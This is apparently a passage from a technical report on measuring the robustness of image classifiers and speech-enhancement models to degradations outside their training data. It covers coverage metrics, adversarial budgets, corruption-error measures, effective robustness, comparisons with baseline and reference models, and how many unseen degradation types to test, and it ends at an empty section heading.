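Software engineers often test pairs instead. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors and 25 settings for each choice, which makes 250 pairs of settings. Each test contains ten pairs, so 25 tests are enough if no pair occurs twice. One way to achieve this is to number the levels from 0 to 4 and run the first two factors, a and b, through all 25 combinations. The levels of the other three factors are then the remainders of a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b after division by 5. If a = 2 and b = 4, for example, the test uses levels 2, 4, 1, 0 and 4.

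The 25 tests contain few of the larger combinations:

| Factors considered together | Combinations of settings | Included in the 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 250 | 250 (100%) |
| Three | 1,250 | 250 (20%) |
| Four | 3,125 | 125 (4%) |
| Five | 3,125 | 25 (0.8%) |

If a model fails only when heavy fog, low light and strong blur occur together, the tests have a one in five chance of including that combination. Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most failures involve only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). The same may not be true of neural networks. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised attempts to apply combinatorial coverage to deep learning.

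VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, shows what coverage of pairs can miss. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use it as their example in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, which aims to turn EASA's demand for completeness into a procedure. The system's ODD has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice.

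They divided each variable into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flew level in all their scenarios, and by no longer distinguishing between previous pieces of advice. They then removed the combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or could not get dangerously close in time, which left 76,416. For example, the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, so with ten seconds left it can't come within 100 feet of an aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below it.

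The existing test data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the original scenarios for coverage, so the low figure isn't surprising, but it shows that a very large dataset can leave most of an ODD untested.

Stefani and colleagues want a test in every remaining combination of settings, whereas EASA, in its wording on performance, asks only for pairs. Before the second reduction, three variables remain, with 100, 60 and 32 bins, and 6,000 tests could cover every pair of settings. But the danger depends on all three: how far apart the aircraft are, how fast one is climbing or descending, and how much time is left. Tests could therefore cover every pair and still miss many of the encounters that end in a collision.

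Full coverage wouldn't prove the system safe either. A bin counts as covered once one scenario falls into it, whatever the system did there, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in one bin is below 1% takes about 300 error-free tests, or about 23 million for all 76,416 bins. A team that can't run that many has to assume that the system behaves similarly in neighbouring bins, which is the smoothness assumption again. And because the reduced list fixes the other aircraft's vertical speed, even perfect coverage of it would include no encounter with a climbing aircraft.

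### Which test combinations are new?

Combinations can also show how far a test set goes beyond the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a measure for this called set difference combinatorial coverage. For combinations of t factors, it is

(combinations in the test data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the test data)

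The result is 0 if the training data contains every tested combination and 1 if it contains none of them.

Suppose a team trains on clean, noisy and blurred photographs, but never on photographs with both noise and blur. It then tests on photographs with noise alone and photographs with both. For single factors (t = 1), the measure is 0 because noise and blur each occur in training. For pairs (t = 2), it is 0.5 because one of the two tested combinations, noise with blur, is new. The measure therefore detects new combinations of trained types, which a list of the types alone would not show.

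For continuous levels, whether a test level counts as covered depends on how the team divides the scale into bins. The held-out level of σ = 0.15 counts as covered if one bin runs from 0.10 to 0.20, but as new if each level has its own bin, although the model may handle it just as well. The measure also covers only the factors on the team's list, so a test set full of motion-blurred photographs can still score 0 if the list doesn't include motion blur.

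### Attacks with a budget

In many adversarial tests, an attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, called the budget. A model's true worst-case accuracy at one budget is the minimum it can have at any smaller budget, with no assumption about smoothness. Every change allowed with a budget of 2/255 of the brightness range is also allowed with 4/255, so if no change within the larger budget can fool the model on a given photograph, no change within the smaller one can either. If a model's true worst-case accuracy is 60% at 4/255, we therefore know it is at least 60% at 2/255 without running a second test.

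This logic doesn't apply to average scores, even when the allowed changes are nested in the same way. Suppose a larger budget allows ten changes to a photograph and the model is right on nine, while a smaller budget allows only two of the ten, including the one it gets wrong. The average is 90% for the larger budget and 50% for the smaller, although the worst case is a failure for both.

In real experiments, average accuracy can also rise when the noise limit rises. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with uniform noise up to various limits. The highest accuracy came from networks trained with noise up to 0.02 and tested with noise up to 0.01, so those networks did slightly better on mildly noisy photographs than on clean ones. For Gaussian noise and blur,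 the stronger test doesn't even contain the weaker one. A test at σ = 0.20 almost never produces noise as weak as a test at σ = 0.10 does, and a test with long smears doesn't include photographs with short ones.

The guarantee also requires the true worst-case accuracy, which evaluators rarely know because search programs can miss harmful changes. A measured accuracy of 60% at 4/255 therefore means that the true worst-case accuracy is 60% or lower, so it sets no minimum at 2/255. If a search at 2/255 lowers accuracy to 55%, the search at 4/255 must have missed harmful changes, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Formal methods can prove that no harmful change exists, but EASA describes them as currently limited to local evaluations.

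A robustness guarantee covers only changes within its budget. A guarantee for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel doesn't cover even a small sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by far more than that. Budgets that measure size differently overlap only a little. A change with a total (Euclidean) length of 4/255, or about 0.016, always fits within the per-pixel limit, but on a 224-by-224 colour image that limit also allows changes with a length of up to 6.1. The per-pixel guarantee therefore covers all attacks limited by total length only up to 0.016, which is less than 0.3% of 6.1. Robustness beyond the guarantee, whether to other attacks or to ordinary degradations, needs its own test.

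### When the boundary is wrong

Suppose the bolts holding the fruit sorter's camera work loose. The camera vibrates, the photographs blur and accuracy falls towards 55%. The team could have tested every noise level from 0.05 to 0.20 without discovering this problem, because nobody had put vibration on the list. The limits of an ODD are a prediction about how people will use a system and what will happen to it, and that prediction can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

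EASA requires an expert review, which makes omissions less likely. Developers also have to repeat part of the work after some changes of use. If an airline wants to use a model at an airport it isn't approved for, for example, the developers have to review the limits of the ODD, collect data that covers the differences and verify the model again.

Monitoring is the main reply to the objection. The system should check that its inputs stay within the ODD's limits and follow the expected distribution, and that its outputs and its confidence in them remain acceptable. Developers should also record data from daily use and check it for drift. The fruit sorter could estimate the noise in each photograph and stop for an inspection if σ went above 0.20. The team would not need to know how the classifier behaves at σ = 0.30, because the sorter would never act on the classifier's answer there.

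This works well for parameters that somebody thought to measure. A noise monitor would miss the loose camera, because a blurred photograph need not be noisy. The team could add a monitor trained to recognise any unusual photograph, but it would have to generalise to degradations it wasn't trained on. Monitoring also requires a safe alternative when the monitor raises an alarm. The sorter can stop the tray, but a pilot on final approach may have only seconds to take over.

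A monitor's task is still easier than the classifier's, because it only has to detect that something is wrong. Suppose it catches 90% of blurred photographs, and the classifier gets 45% of the rest wrong. The system then acts on a wrong answer for only 4.5% of blurred photographs, compared with 45% without the monitor. These figures are illustrative. To measure the real ones, the team would have to loosen the bolts and take some blurred photographs. Even a team that knows its conditions well therefore needs a few tests outside them, which the classifier can fail as long as the monitor detects the problem.

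## Measuring and comparing the two drops

A team that tests its model both inside and outside the training range ends up with at least two drops to compare, and the comparison can depend on how the team calculates them. Take two made-up image classifiers, A and B. A scores 95% on clean photographs and 76% on degraded ones, while B scores 80% and 62%. If C is the clean score and D the degraded score, both in percent, there are three simple ways to express the damage:

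- The absolute drop is C − D, in percentage points.
- The relative drop is (C − D) / C, the share of the clean score that the model loses.
- The ratio of error rates is (100 − D) / (100 − C), which shows how many times more often the model is wrong on degraded images.

| | A | B | Which looks more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 19 points | 18 points | B |
| Relative drop | 20% | 22.5% | A |
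| Ratio of error rates | 4.8 | 1.9 | B |

A user choosing one of them for degraded photographs should probably choose A, whatever the drops are, because its accuracy on those photographs is 14 points higher.

The ratio of error rates favours B mainly because B makes so many mistakes on clean photographs. Even if both models got every degraded photograph wrong, B's ratio would be only 5, while A's would be 20. The relative drop has a different weakness, because it includes accuracy that a model could get by guessing. With two categories, guessing scores about 50%, so it makes more sense to divide by C − 50. The relative drops are then 42% for A and 60% for B.

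Every drop is also a net figure, because degrading an image can correct some wrong answers as well as spoil correct ones. The invented noise-trained classifier's 6-point drop at σ = 0.15 could mean that noise spoiled 6% of its answers and corrected none, or spoiled 9% and corrected 3%. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found both effects in models that answer questions about images, and warns that the corrections are often unstable.

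### ImageNet-C's corruption error

ImageNet-C has its own measure, which divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For each type of degradation, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(type) = Σ E(model, type, level) / Σ E(AlexNet, type, level)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 types. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

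Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to make easy and hard corruption types comparable, but it also gives them different weights. ResNet-50's scores imply that AlexNet got about 56% of brightened images wrong and about 92% of those with impulse noise. An extra percentage point of error on brightness therefore raises a model's mCE about 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate with its rise above the model's clean error:

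Relative CE(type) = Σ [E(model, type, level) − E(model, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, type, level) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Over the several years between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE got slightly worse. This is because ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on ImageNet-C, slightly more than AlexNet's loss of about 36 (again calculated by working backwards). ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on degraded images because its clean error is lower.

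Clean accuracy doesn't explain every improvement, though. DenseNet-121's clean error of 25.6% is higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE of 73.4% is lower.

Neither version separates covered types from uncovered ones. When Rusak and colleagues trained on the exact noise levels used in the test, the gain on noise would be enough to lower ResNet-50's mCE by about 8 points, even if nothing changed on the other 12 types.

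### Effective robustness

Models with higher clean accuracy may lose fewer points for that reason alone, so it helps to know how much a model of a given clean accuracy usually loses. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) estimates this from a large collection of models. It mostly uses new photographs from other sources rather than degraded images, but the method applies to both.

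Their example is a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the harder test, but they would call the first more robust. To measure this, they plot the two accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against each other and fit a line:

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

Here x is the clean accuracy as a fraction, β(x) is the accuracy to expect on the harder test, and w and b come from the fit. The logit of x is ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit reverses it. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 95% to 97.5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The effective robustness of a model f is then its actual accuracy on the harder test minus the expected one:

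ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Whether classifier A or B looks more robust depends on the line relating ordinary models' clean scores to their scores on the degraded photographs. Suppose ordinary models with clean scores of 95% and 80% typically score 85% and 55% on the degraded photographs. A is then 9 points below expectation and B is 7 above. If those models typically score 73% and 63% instead, A is 3 points above expectation and B is 1 below.

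Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on a newer set of photographs unchanged. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise notes that changing only the size of a training set doesn't affect effective robustness. This makes the measure useful, because a developer can't raise it just by collecting more of the same data, although doing so would reduce the ordinary drop.

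A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 points above the level predicted from their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training. Their clean accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted only a low score. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the trained model's score on the harder test minus the score of the same model without the special training. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

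Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary images, can also explain apparent gains in recent work. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on image changes of continuously varying strength. Larger models had smaller drops, but after the researchers adjusted for clean accuracy, larger models in one family did slightly worse than smaller ones on the changed images (partial correlation of −0.36).

### When the expected score is wrong

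In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out that "clean accuracy" is ambiguous when models have different training data. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using a third set of photographs as the harder test. The YFCC models mostly seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead.

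This happens because a model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training. The line therefore predicts a low score on the harder test too, and the model easily exceeds that prediction.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict the harder score from both ordinary tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

On one set of small photographs, the margin by which ImageNet-trained models exceeded expected performance fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The advantage earlier researchers had found for CLIP-like models also shrank.

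The same problem affects a model trained on noisy images, because clean photographs match only part of its training. An evaluator could predict its blur score from the blur scores of models that do about as well on both clean images and the noise covered in its training. If the model scores no higher than predicted, there is no sign of extra robustness to blur.

The line may also not exist. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the usual trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the harder test. Even when the line exists, fitting it takes dozens of models, and a team may have only one classifier.

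### Why not subtract one drop from the other?

The difference between the out-of-corpus drop and the in-corpus drop may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. The invented classifier lost 6 points at σ = 0.15 and 28 at σ = 0.30, but the noise at σ = 0.30 was also stronger, which could account for some of the 22-point difference.

But σ = 0.30 also hides more of the photograph than σ = 0.15. A classifier trained only on clean images would probably also lose more points at 0.30 than at 0.15, even though neither level was in its training data. The 22 points therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar noise and a harder test, and we can't tell from the two drops alone how much each contributes.

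The error can go the other way when the unfamiliar test is easier. On one familiar dataset, PGE-SAM's score dropped 2.3 points on the new, milder pipeline and 8.1 points on its training pipeline. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives −5.8 points, which makes it look as if unfamiliarity helped.

Expressing both drops as percentages or error ratios doesn't correct for one test being harder than the other, because a harder test raises those measures too. An evaluator could build two test sets of equal difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar, but that takes a lot of work. Running other models on the same tests is usually easier.

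### Comparing with a baseline model

A baseline model is the same model trained without the degraded data. The gain from training on that data is

gain = score of the trained model − score of the baseline model

on the same test images. This is the same calculation as Taori and colleagues' relative robustness. Because both models take the same test, a hard test lowers both scores, and the gain shows what the extra training contributed.

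If the gain is large on familiar degradations and close to zero on unfamiliar ones, the training mostly gave coverage. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the share of the benefit that survives:

share kept = gain on unfamiliar degradations / gain on familiar ones

The results of Mintun and colleagues suit this calculation well because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar are about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. Mintun and colleagues publish only the error rates, so the gains and shares below are this report's own calculations from those rates.

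| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept | Share kept without blue-noise sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 65% | 21% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% | 34% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% | 38% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% | 39% |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% | 6% |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% | 11% |
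| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% | 4% |

On the new benchmark, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about 13%, so most of Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C seems to come from the similarity between its augmentations and the test's corruptions.

The last column leaves out the blue-noise sample, which resembles impulse noise. Without that sample, the learned noise keeps only 6% of its gain instead of 41%, so nearly all of its apparent generalisation came from one degradation that was probably similar to its training noise. The two methods that use DeepAugment now keep the largest shares of their gains, and AutoAugment falls from first place to fourth.

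A method can also keep a larger share of its gain but help less. AutoAugment keeps 65% of a small gain, so it gains 2 points on the new benchmark, while the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix keeps a smaller share but gains 9.4 points. Small gains also make the share unstable. If AutoAugment's gain on the new benchmark were half a point larger or smaller, its share would be 81% or 48%.

A method's share can also change with the dataset and benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues tested three of the methods on small CIFAR-10 photographs with a similar pair of benchmarks. AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. All three shares are higher than those in the first column of shares, but the order is the same.

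The baseline has to match the trained model in everything except the degraded data. In the table, the learned noise row and the two DeepAugment rows don't quite meet this condition, because other groups trained those models. For models trained on web data, a proper baseline is usually impractical because it is hard to remove every blurred photograph.

Comparing gains is also harder when the two test sets are not equally difficult for the baseline. If the baseline already scores 95% on the unfamiliar set, training can add at most 5 points. On a harder set, some images may be so badly damaged that no training could help. To find out how much improvement was possible, an evaluator needs to train a model on the tested degradation itself.

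### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model is one trained directly on the tested degradation. If R is its score on the degraded test images, the original model's drop splits into two parts:

C − D = (R − D) + (C − R)

The first part, R − D, is the loss that training on the degradation removed. The second, C − R, is the loss that remained. A large first part means that the images still held usable information that the original model had not learned to use.

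An experiment by Li and colleagues on LAION-C allows this split. They fine-tuned a large web-trained model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the benchmark's six degradations applied. The first two columns below show their results, and the other columns split the drop from the original clean score of 99.8%.

| Type | Before | After | Drop before | Removed by training | Remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
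| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 75.2 points | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 54.6 | 35.4 | 19.2 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 35.4 | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 30.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 11.6 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

The drop was 75 points for stickers and 49 for vertical lines, but training removed almost the same amount from each. Most of the extra loss on stickers remained after training, probably because stickers cover so much of the object. The original model did nearly as badly on the highest level of vertical lines, scoring 19.4%, but the fine-tuned model scored 90.0%. That level was unfamiliar to the original model, but its images were not especially short of information.

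Li and colleagues caution that the fine-tuned model probably relies on "spurious" cues that people wouldn't use. For example, it may have learned patterns in how the software draws the vertical lines instead of getting better at recognising a dog behind them. Its score measures how much learnable signal is left, and they don't expect an ordinary model to reach it. The 42.8 points lost on stickers are therefore avoidable for a model trained on them, but perhaps not for other models.

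Li and colleagues think more careful fine-tuning might raise the scores further, so the drop that remained isn't a firm limit either. A badly trained reference model would make a degradation look harder than it is, and the rain results in *From Snow to Rain* showed that training at the tested level isn't always the best preparation for it.

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's clean accuracy slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. This barely affects the split but greatly affects the ratio of error rates. For the checkerboard, the ratio fell from 59 (11.8 / 0.2) to 2.75 (2.2 / 0.8). It would have fallen only to 11 if clean accuracy had stayed the same, so the rest of the apparent improvement comes from the model getting worse at clean photographs.

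### The generalisation gap in speech

*Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems* (Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May, 2023) turns the comparison with a reference model into a full procedure. Speech enhancement programs remove background noise and echo from recordings. Researchers usually test them on a new collection of recordings, which may be easier or harder than the old one. Steady noise is easier to remove than noise that fluctuates like speech, so a program's score can rise on a new test even if it was narrowly trained, or fall even if it is robust.

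They used five databases of speech, five of noise and five of room acoustics. The procedure works like this:

1. Choose one database of each kind, or four of each kind, and train a program on mixtures of them.
2. Test it on mixtures from the databases left out.
3. Train a reference program, with the same design and the same 30 hours of audio, on the databases left out.
4. Test the reference on the same test mixtures. No utterance, stretch of noise or room recording appears in both training and testing.
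5. Divide the difference between the two scores by the reference's score.
6. Repeat with other choices of databases, five in all, and average the results.

In symbols, if Eᵢ is the program's score in round i and E_ref,i is the reference's, the generalisation gap is

G = 100 × (1/F) × Σ (Eᵢ − E_ref,i) / E_ref,i

where F is the number of rounds. A gap of zero means that the program does as well as one that practised on the test conditions, and a negative gap means that it does worse.

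The table covers two of the four designs Gonzalez and colleagues tested, a small, simple network and the more modern Conv-TasNet, in the case where speech, noise and room all come from new databases. Scores are improvements in signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. The paper reports the gap as a percentage, and the split in decibels comes from subtracting its average scores.

| Program | Databases of each kind in training | Familiar test | New test | Drop | Part due to difficulty | Part due to poor generalisation |
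|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | 6.30 | 3.78 | 2.52 | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| Simple network | 4 | 5.47 | 5.19 | 0.28 | −0.83 | 1.11 |
| Conv-TasNet | 1 | 9.24 | 3.09 | 6.15 | 0.74 | 5.41 |
| Conv-TasNet | 4 | 8.50 | 6.24 | 2.26 | −0.74 | 3.00 |

The second row shows that an ordinary drop can be small even when a network generalises imperfectly. The simple network lost only 0.28 dB on the new databases, but the reference program scored 6.30 dB on the same test, so the network was 1.11 dB short of what its design could achieve there. Most of this shortfall didn't appear in the ordinary drop because the new test was easier.

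When trained on only one database of each kind, Conv-TasNet did better than the simple network on familiar tests but worse on new ones. With four of each, it did better on both, although its generalisation gap was still larger. New voices reduced performance the most for all the designs, while new noises reduced it little once the designs had trained on four noise databases. For three of the four designs, the gap for new noises alone was then no more than 5% on this measure.

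The repetition also matters because, even on familiar tests, the simple network's score ranged from 3.94 to 7.75 dB depending on which databases Gonzalez and colleagues used. Someone who ran only one round could get a flattering result by luck or by choosing the round.

They also describe a weakness of their method. When a program is trained on four databases, its reference is trained only on the fifth. Programs trained on a narrow range of material tend to do better on that material than programs trained on a wide range. Some of the 1.11 dB may therefore come from the program's broader training, and the −0.83 dB may partly reflect the reference's narrow training as well as an easier test. They considered training the reference on all five databases instead, but then the two programs' training data would become more alike as the number of databases grew, and the gap would shrink for that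 reason alone.

An image team has the same choice of reference model. One trained only on blurred photographs shows how well a model can do when trained for blur alone, while one trained on clean, noisy and blurred photographs shows how much the team would gain by adding blur to its existing data. The second is usually more useful to a developer, as long as the team says which reference it used.

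### The invented classifier, completed

To make both comparisons for the invented classifier, suppose its team trains a baseline on clean photographs only. It also trains two reference models, one on the original data plus noise at σ = 0.30 and the other on the original data plus motion blur. All the scores are invented.

| Test | Baseline | Noise-trained | Reference | Gain from noise training | Drop | Avoidable | Remaining |
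|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 90% | – | −1 | – | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.15 | 50% | 84% | – | 34 | 6 | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.30 | 20% | 62% | 70% | 42 | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 54% | 55% | 80% | 1 | 35 | 25 | 10 |

The two out-of-corpus drops, 28 points at σ = 0.30 and 35 points on motion blur, are fairly similar in size but have different causes. At σ = 0.30, noise training raised the score by 42 points, more than it did at the held-out level inside the range, so its benefit extends beyond the trained levels. Only 8 of the 28 points were avoidable, so most of that loss comes from the strength of the noise. On motion blur, noise training raised the score by only 1 point, and 25 of the 35 points were avoidable.

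The baseline also shows the problem with subtracting the drops. It lost 41 points at σ = 0.15 and 71 at σ = 0.30, a difference of 30, although it had trained on neither level. The noise-trained classifier's difference was smaller, at 22 points, so it isn't evidence that the classifier handled the unfamiliar level badly. On motion blur, however, the baseline lost 37 points, slightly less than at σ = 0.15, so the noise-trained classifier's 29-point difference comes from training that helped with noise but not with blur.

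Both comparisons fit into one figure, the share of the possible gain that the training achieved:

(trained − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

This measure is 42 / 50, or 84%, at σ = 0.30 and 1 / 26, or about 4%, on motion blur. Mu and Gilmer's digit recogniser scored about a sixth on the same measure for corruption types left out of its training.

These figures also help the team decide what to add to the training data. Adding noise at σ = 0.30 would gain about 8 points at that noise level. Adding motion blur would gain about 25 points on blurred photographs, which is well worthwhile if the camera might come loose.

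## How many unseen degradations to test and what to report

So far, the invented classifier's team has tested it on only one type of degradation absent from its training, motion blur. The team would like to make a claim about unseen degradations in general. The sample size for that claim is the number of unseen types tested, which is one, regardless of how many photographs the team used.

More photographs don't help. If the team tests motion blur on 50,000 photographs and the classifier scores 55%, the standard error is

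√(0.55 × 0.45 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 points. The team then knows very precisely how the classifier handles this motion blur, and still knows nothing about fog.

Suppose the team adds four more types, none of which is in the training data. The results are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Unseen type | Baseline model | Noise-trained classifier | Drop | Gain from noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
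| Motion blur | 54% | 55% | 35 points | 1 |
| Fog | 62% | 60% | 30 | −2 |
| Water drops on the lens | 68% | 70% | 20 | 2 |
| Pixelation | 70% | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| Elastic stretching | 86% | 85% | 5 | −1 |

The five drops average 21 points and have a standard deviation of 12. The 95% interval for the mean drop over all such types is

21 ± 2.776 × 12 / √5 ≈ 21 ± 15

so the mean could be anywhere from 6 to 36 points. (The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five results give only a rough idea of the standard deviation.) Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the differences between types.

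A team may care more about how often the classifier fails badly than about the average. Suppose it defines a failure in advance as a drop of more than 25 points, tests ten types and finds no failures. If a share p of all types would cause a failure, the chance that all ten pass is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 26%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of types that cause failure is about 26%.

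| Unseen types tested | Margin for the mean drop, if the standard deviation is 12 | Upper bound on the share that fail, if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±15 points | 45% |
| 10 | ±9 | 26% |
| 20 | ±6 | 14% |
| 59 | ±3 | 5% |

A standard deviation of 12 points isn't especially high. Mintun and colleagues published error rates for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the ten corruption types in ImageNet-C-bar. Those rates range from 32.4% to 84.7%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

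The benefit of a training method can also vary a lot between types. AugMix lowered the error on those ten types by 5.3 points on average, but by 25.4 points on blue-noise sample and by almost nothing on several others. The average error varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs, so AugMix clearly helps on these ten types. But if we treat the ten types as the sample, the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from about −0.6 to 11.1 points, so it is less certain that AugMix would help on another ten.

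Papers often report only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of data. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, applies ten types of degradation and gives the mean and standard deviation over five splits of the data. The standard deviation shows how much the result depends on which characters the model trained on, but not how much it depends on the choice of degradations. To test whether a model copes with new writers, the benchmark correctly splits the data by writer, holding out everything written by 226 of its 753 writers.

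### Why the intervals are too narrow

These calculations assume that the tested types are a random draw from the degradations the model will meet. They never are, because nobody has a list of future degradations to draw from. Researchers pick types that software can imitate or that earlier benchmarks used, though Mintun and colleagues deliberately picked types unlike those in ImageNet-C. The fruit sorter's camera came loose because of its bolts, which no benchmark designer had in mind when choosing types.

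The types in a benchmark also usually fall into families, and a model that copes with one blur will often cope with another. If drops within a family have a correlation of 0.5 and drops in different families are unrelated, ImageNet-C's 15 types, in four families, carry about as much information as six unrelated types.

An interval calculated from the tested types is therefore best treated as the minimum uncertainty, because it leaves out any uncertainty from how the team chose those types.

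### Leaving out types and families

A team with a fixed collection of degradation types can test on every one of them by using a leave-one-out design. The team trains on all the types but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each type has been left out once. Mu and Gilmer did this with their 31 types and got 31 results on left-out types, far more than a single split into training and test types would have given.

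When only one degradation is left out, its close relatives stay in the training data. A model tested on Gaussian noise may have trained on shot noise, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles noise in general. Leaving out a whole family at a time avoids most of this problem, and with ImageNet-C's four families it takes only four rounds of training. But it also gives only four results, and some degradations resemble those in other families. Frosted-glass blur, for example, shuffles nearby pixels and can act more like noise than blur.

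Either way, the scores measure the training method rather than the released model. If a team then releases a model trained on all its degradation types, it has no unseen types left to test that model on.

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, used the family design to study tuning, which is the choice of settings such as how strongly to apply each training method. They tuned on three of the four families and tested on the fourth. In one run with noise as the held-out family, the error on noise depended heavily on the images used for tuning:

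| Images used for tuning | Error on noise |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 48.9% |
| The other three families | 21.4% |
| Noise itself | 13.8% |

Tuning on the other families gave most of the improvement, which is encouraging, although this is a single run. Tuning on noise lowered the error by another 7.6 points. A team that tuned on noise and still called it "unseen" would understate its error by about a third.

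This can happen even if the models never train on the test images. One of the settings adds Gaussian noise to the training images. A search guided by scores on noisy images can increase that noise, so the test influences the training data.

### Separate types for tuning and testing

Mintun and colleagues describe robustness to degradation as a second learning problem on top of image classification. Its examples are changes to photographs rather than the photographs themselves, with the augmentations as the training set and the benchmark's degradations as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 types of degradation and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations.

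They argue that with only 15 types of degradation, researchers should follow the standard practice of keeping separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. People have been able to skip this step for photographs because image datasets are large. The tuning types should also be unlike the test types.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied ImageNet-C's four spare types for exactly this purpose, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the test types.

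Researchers still use this split. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tunes the methods it compares on the four spare degradation types of CIFAR-100-C, a version of the benchmark for small photographs, and tests them on the other 15. This is much better than tuning on the 15 directly, and it treats all the methods alike. But the scores measure performance on types related to those used for tuning, and they may be too high for the methods with the most settings to adjust.

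*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, discusses the same choice for new users and devices. A developer can tune on data like the training data, on training groups held out in turn, or on the test group itself. Tuning on data like the training data may select a model that does badly on the new group. Tuning on the test group, called oracle selection, accurately reflects performance on that group but leaks information from the test, and *HAROOD* doesn't consider it valid for benchmarking.

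Even a little tuning on the test types can inflate the score. Suppose ten settings are equally good in the long run, but their averages over five test types differ by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring setting will look about 4.6 points better than it is.

Setting types aside for tuning makes the estimate of the mean drop less precise, though, because fewer are left for testing. If the invented classifier's team used two of its five unseen types for tuning, it would have three left. With the same standard deviation of 12, the margin for the mean drop would grow from 15 points to 30. The team would do better to create more types, or to tune on clean photographs and accept a slightly worse classifier.

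### Testing the same images under different changes

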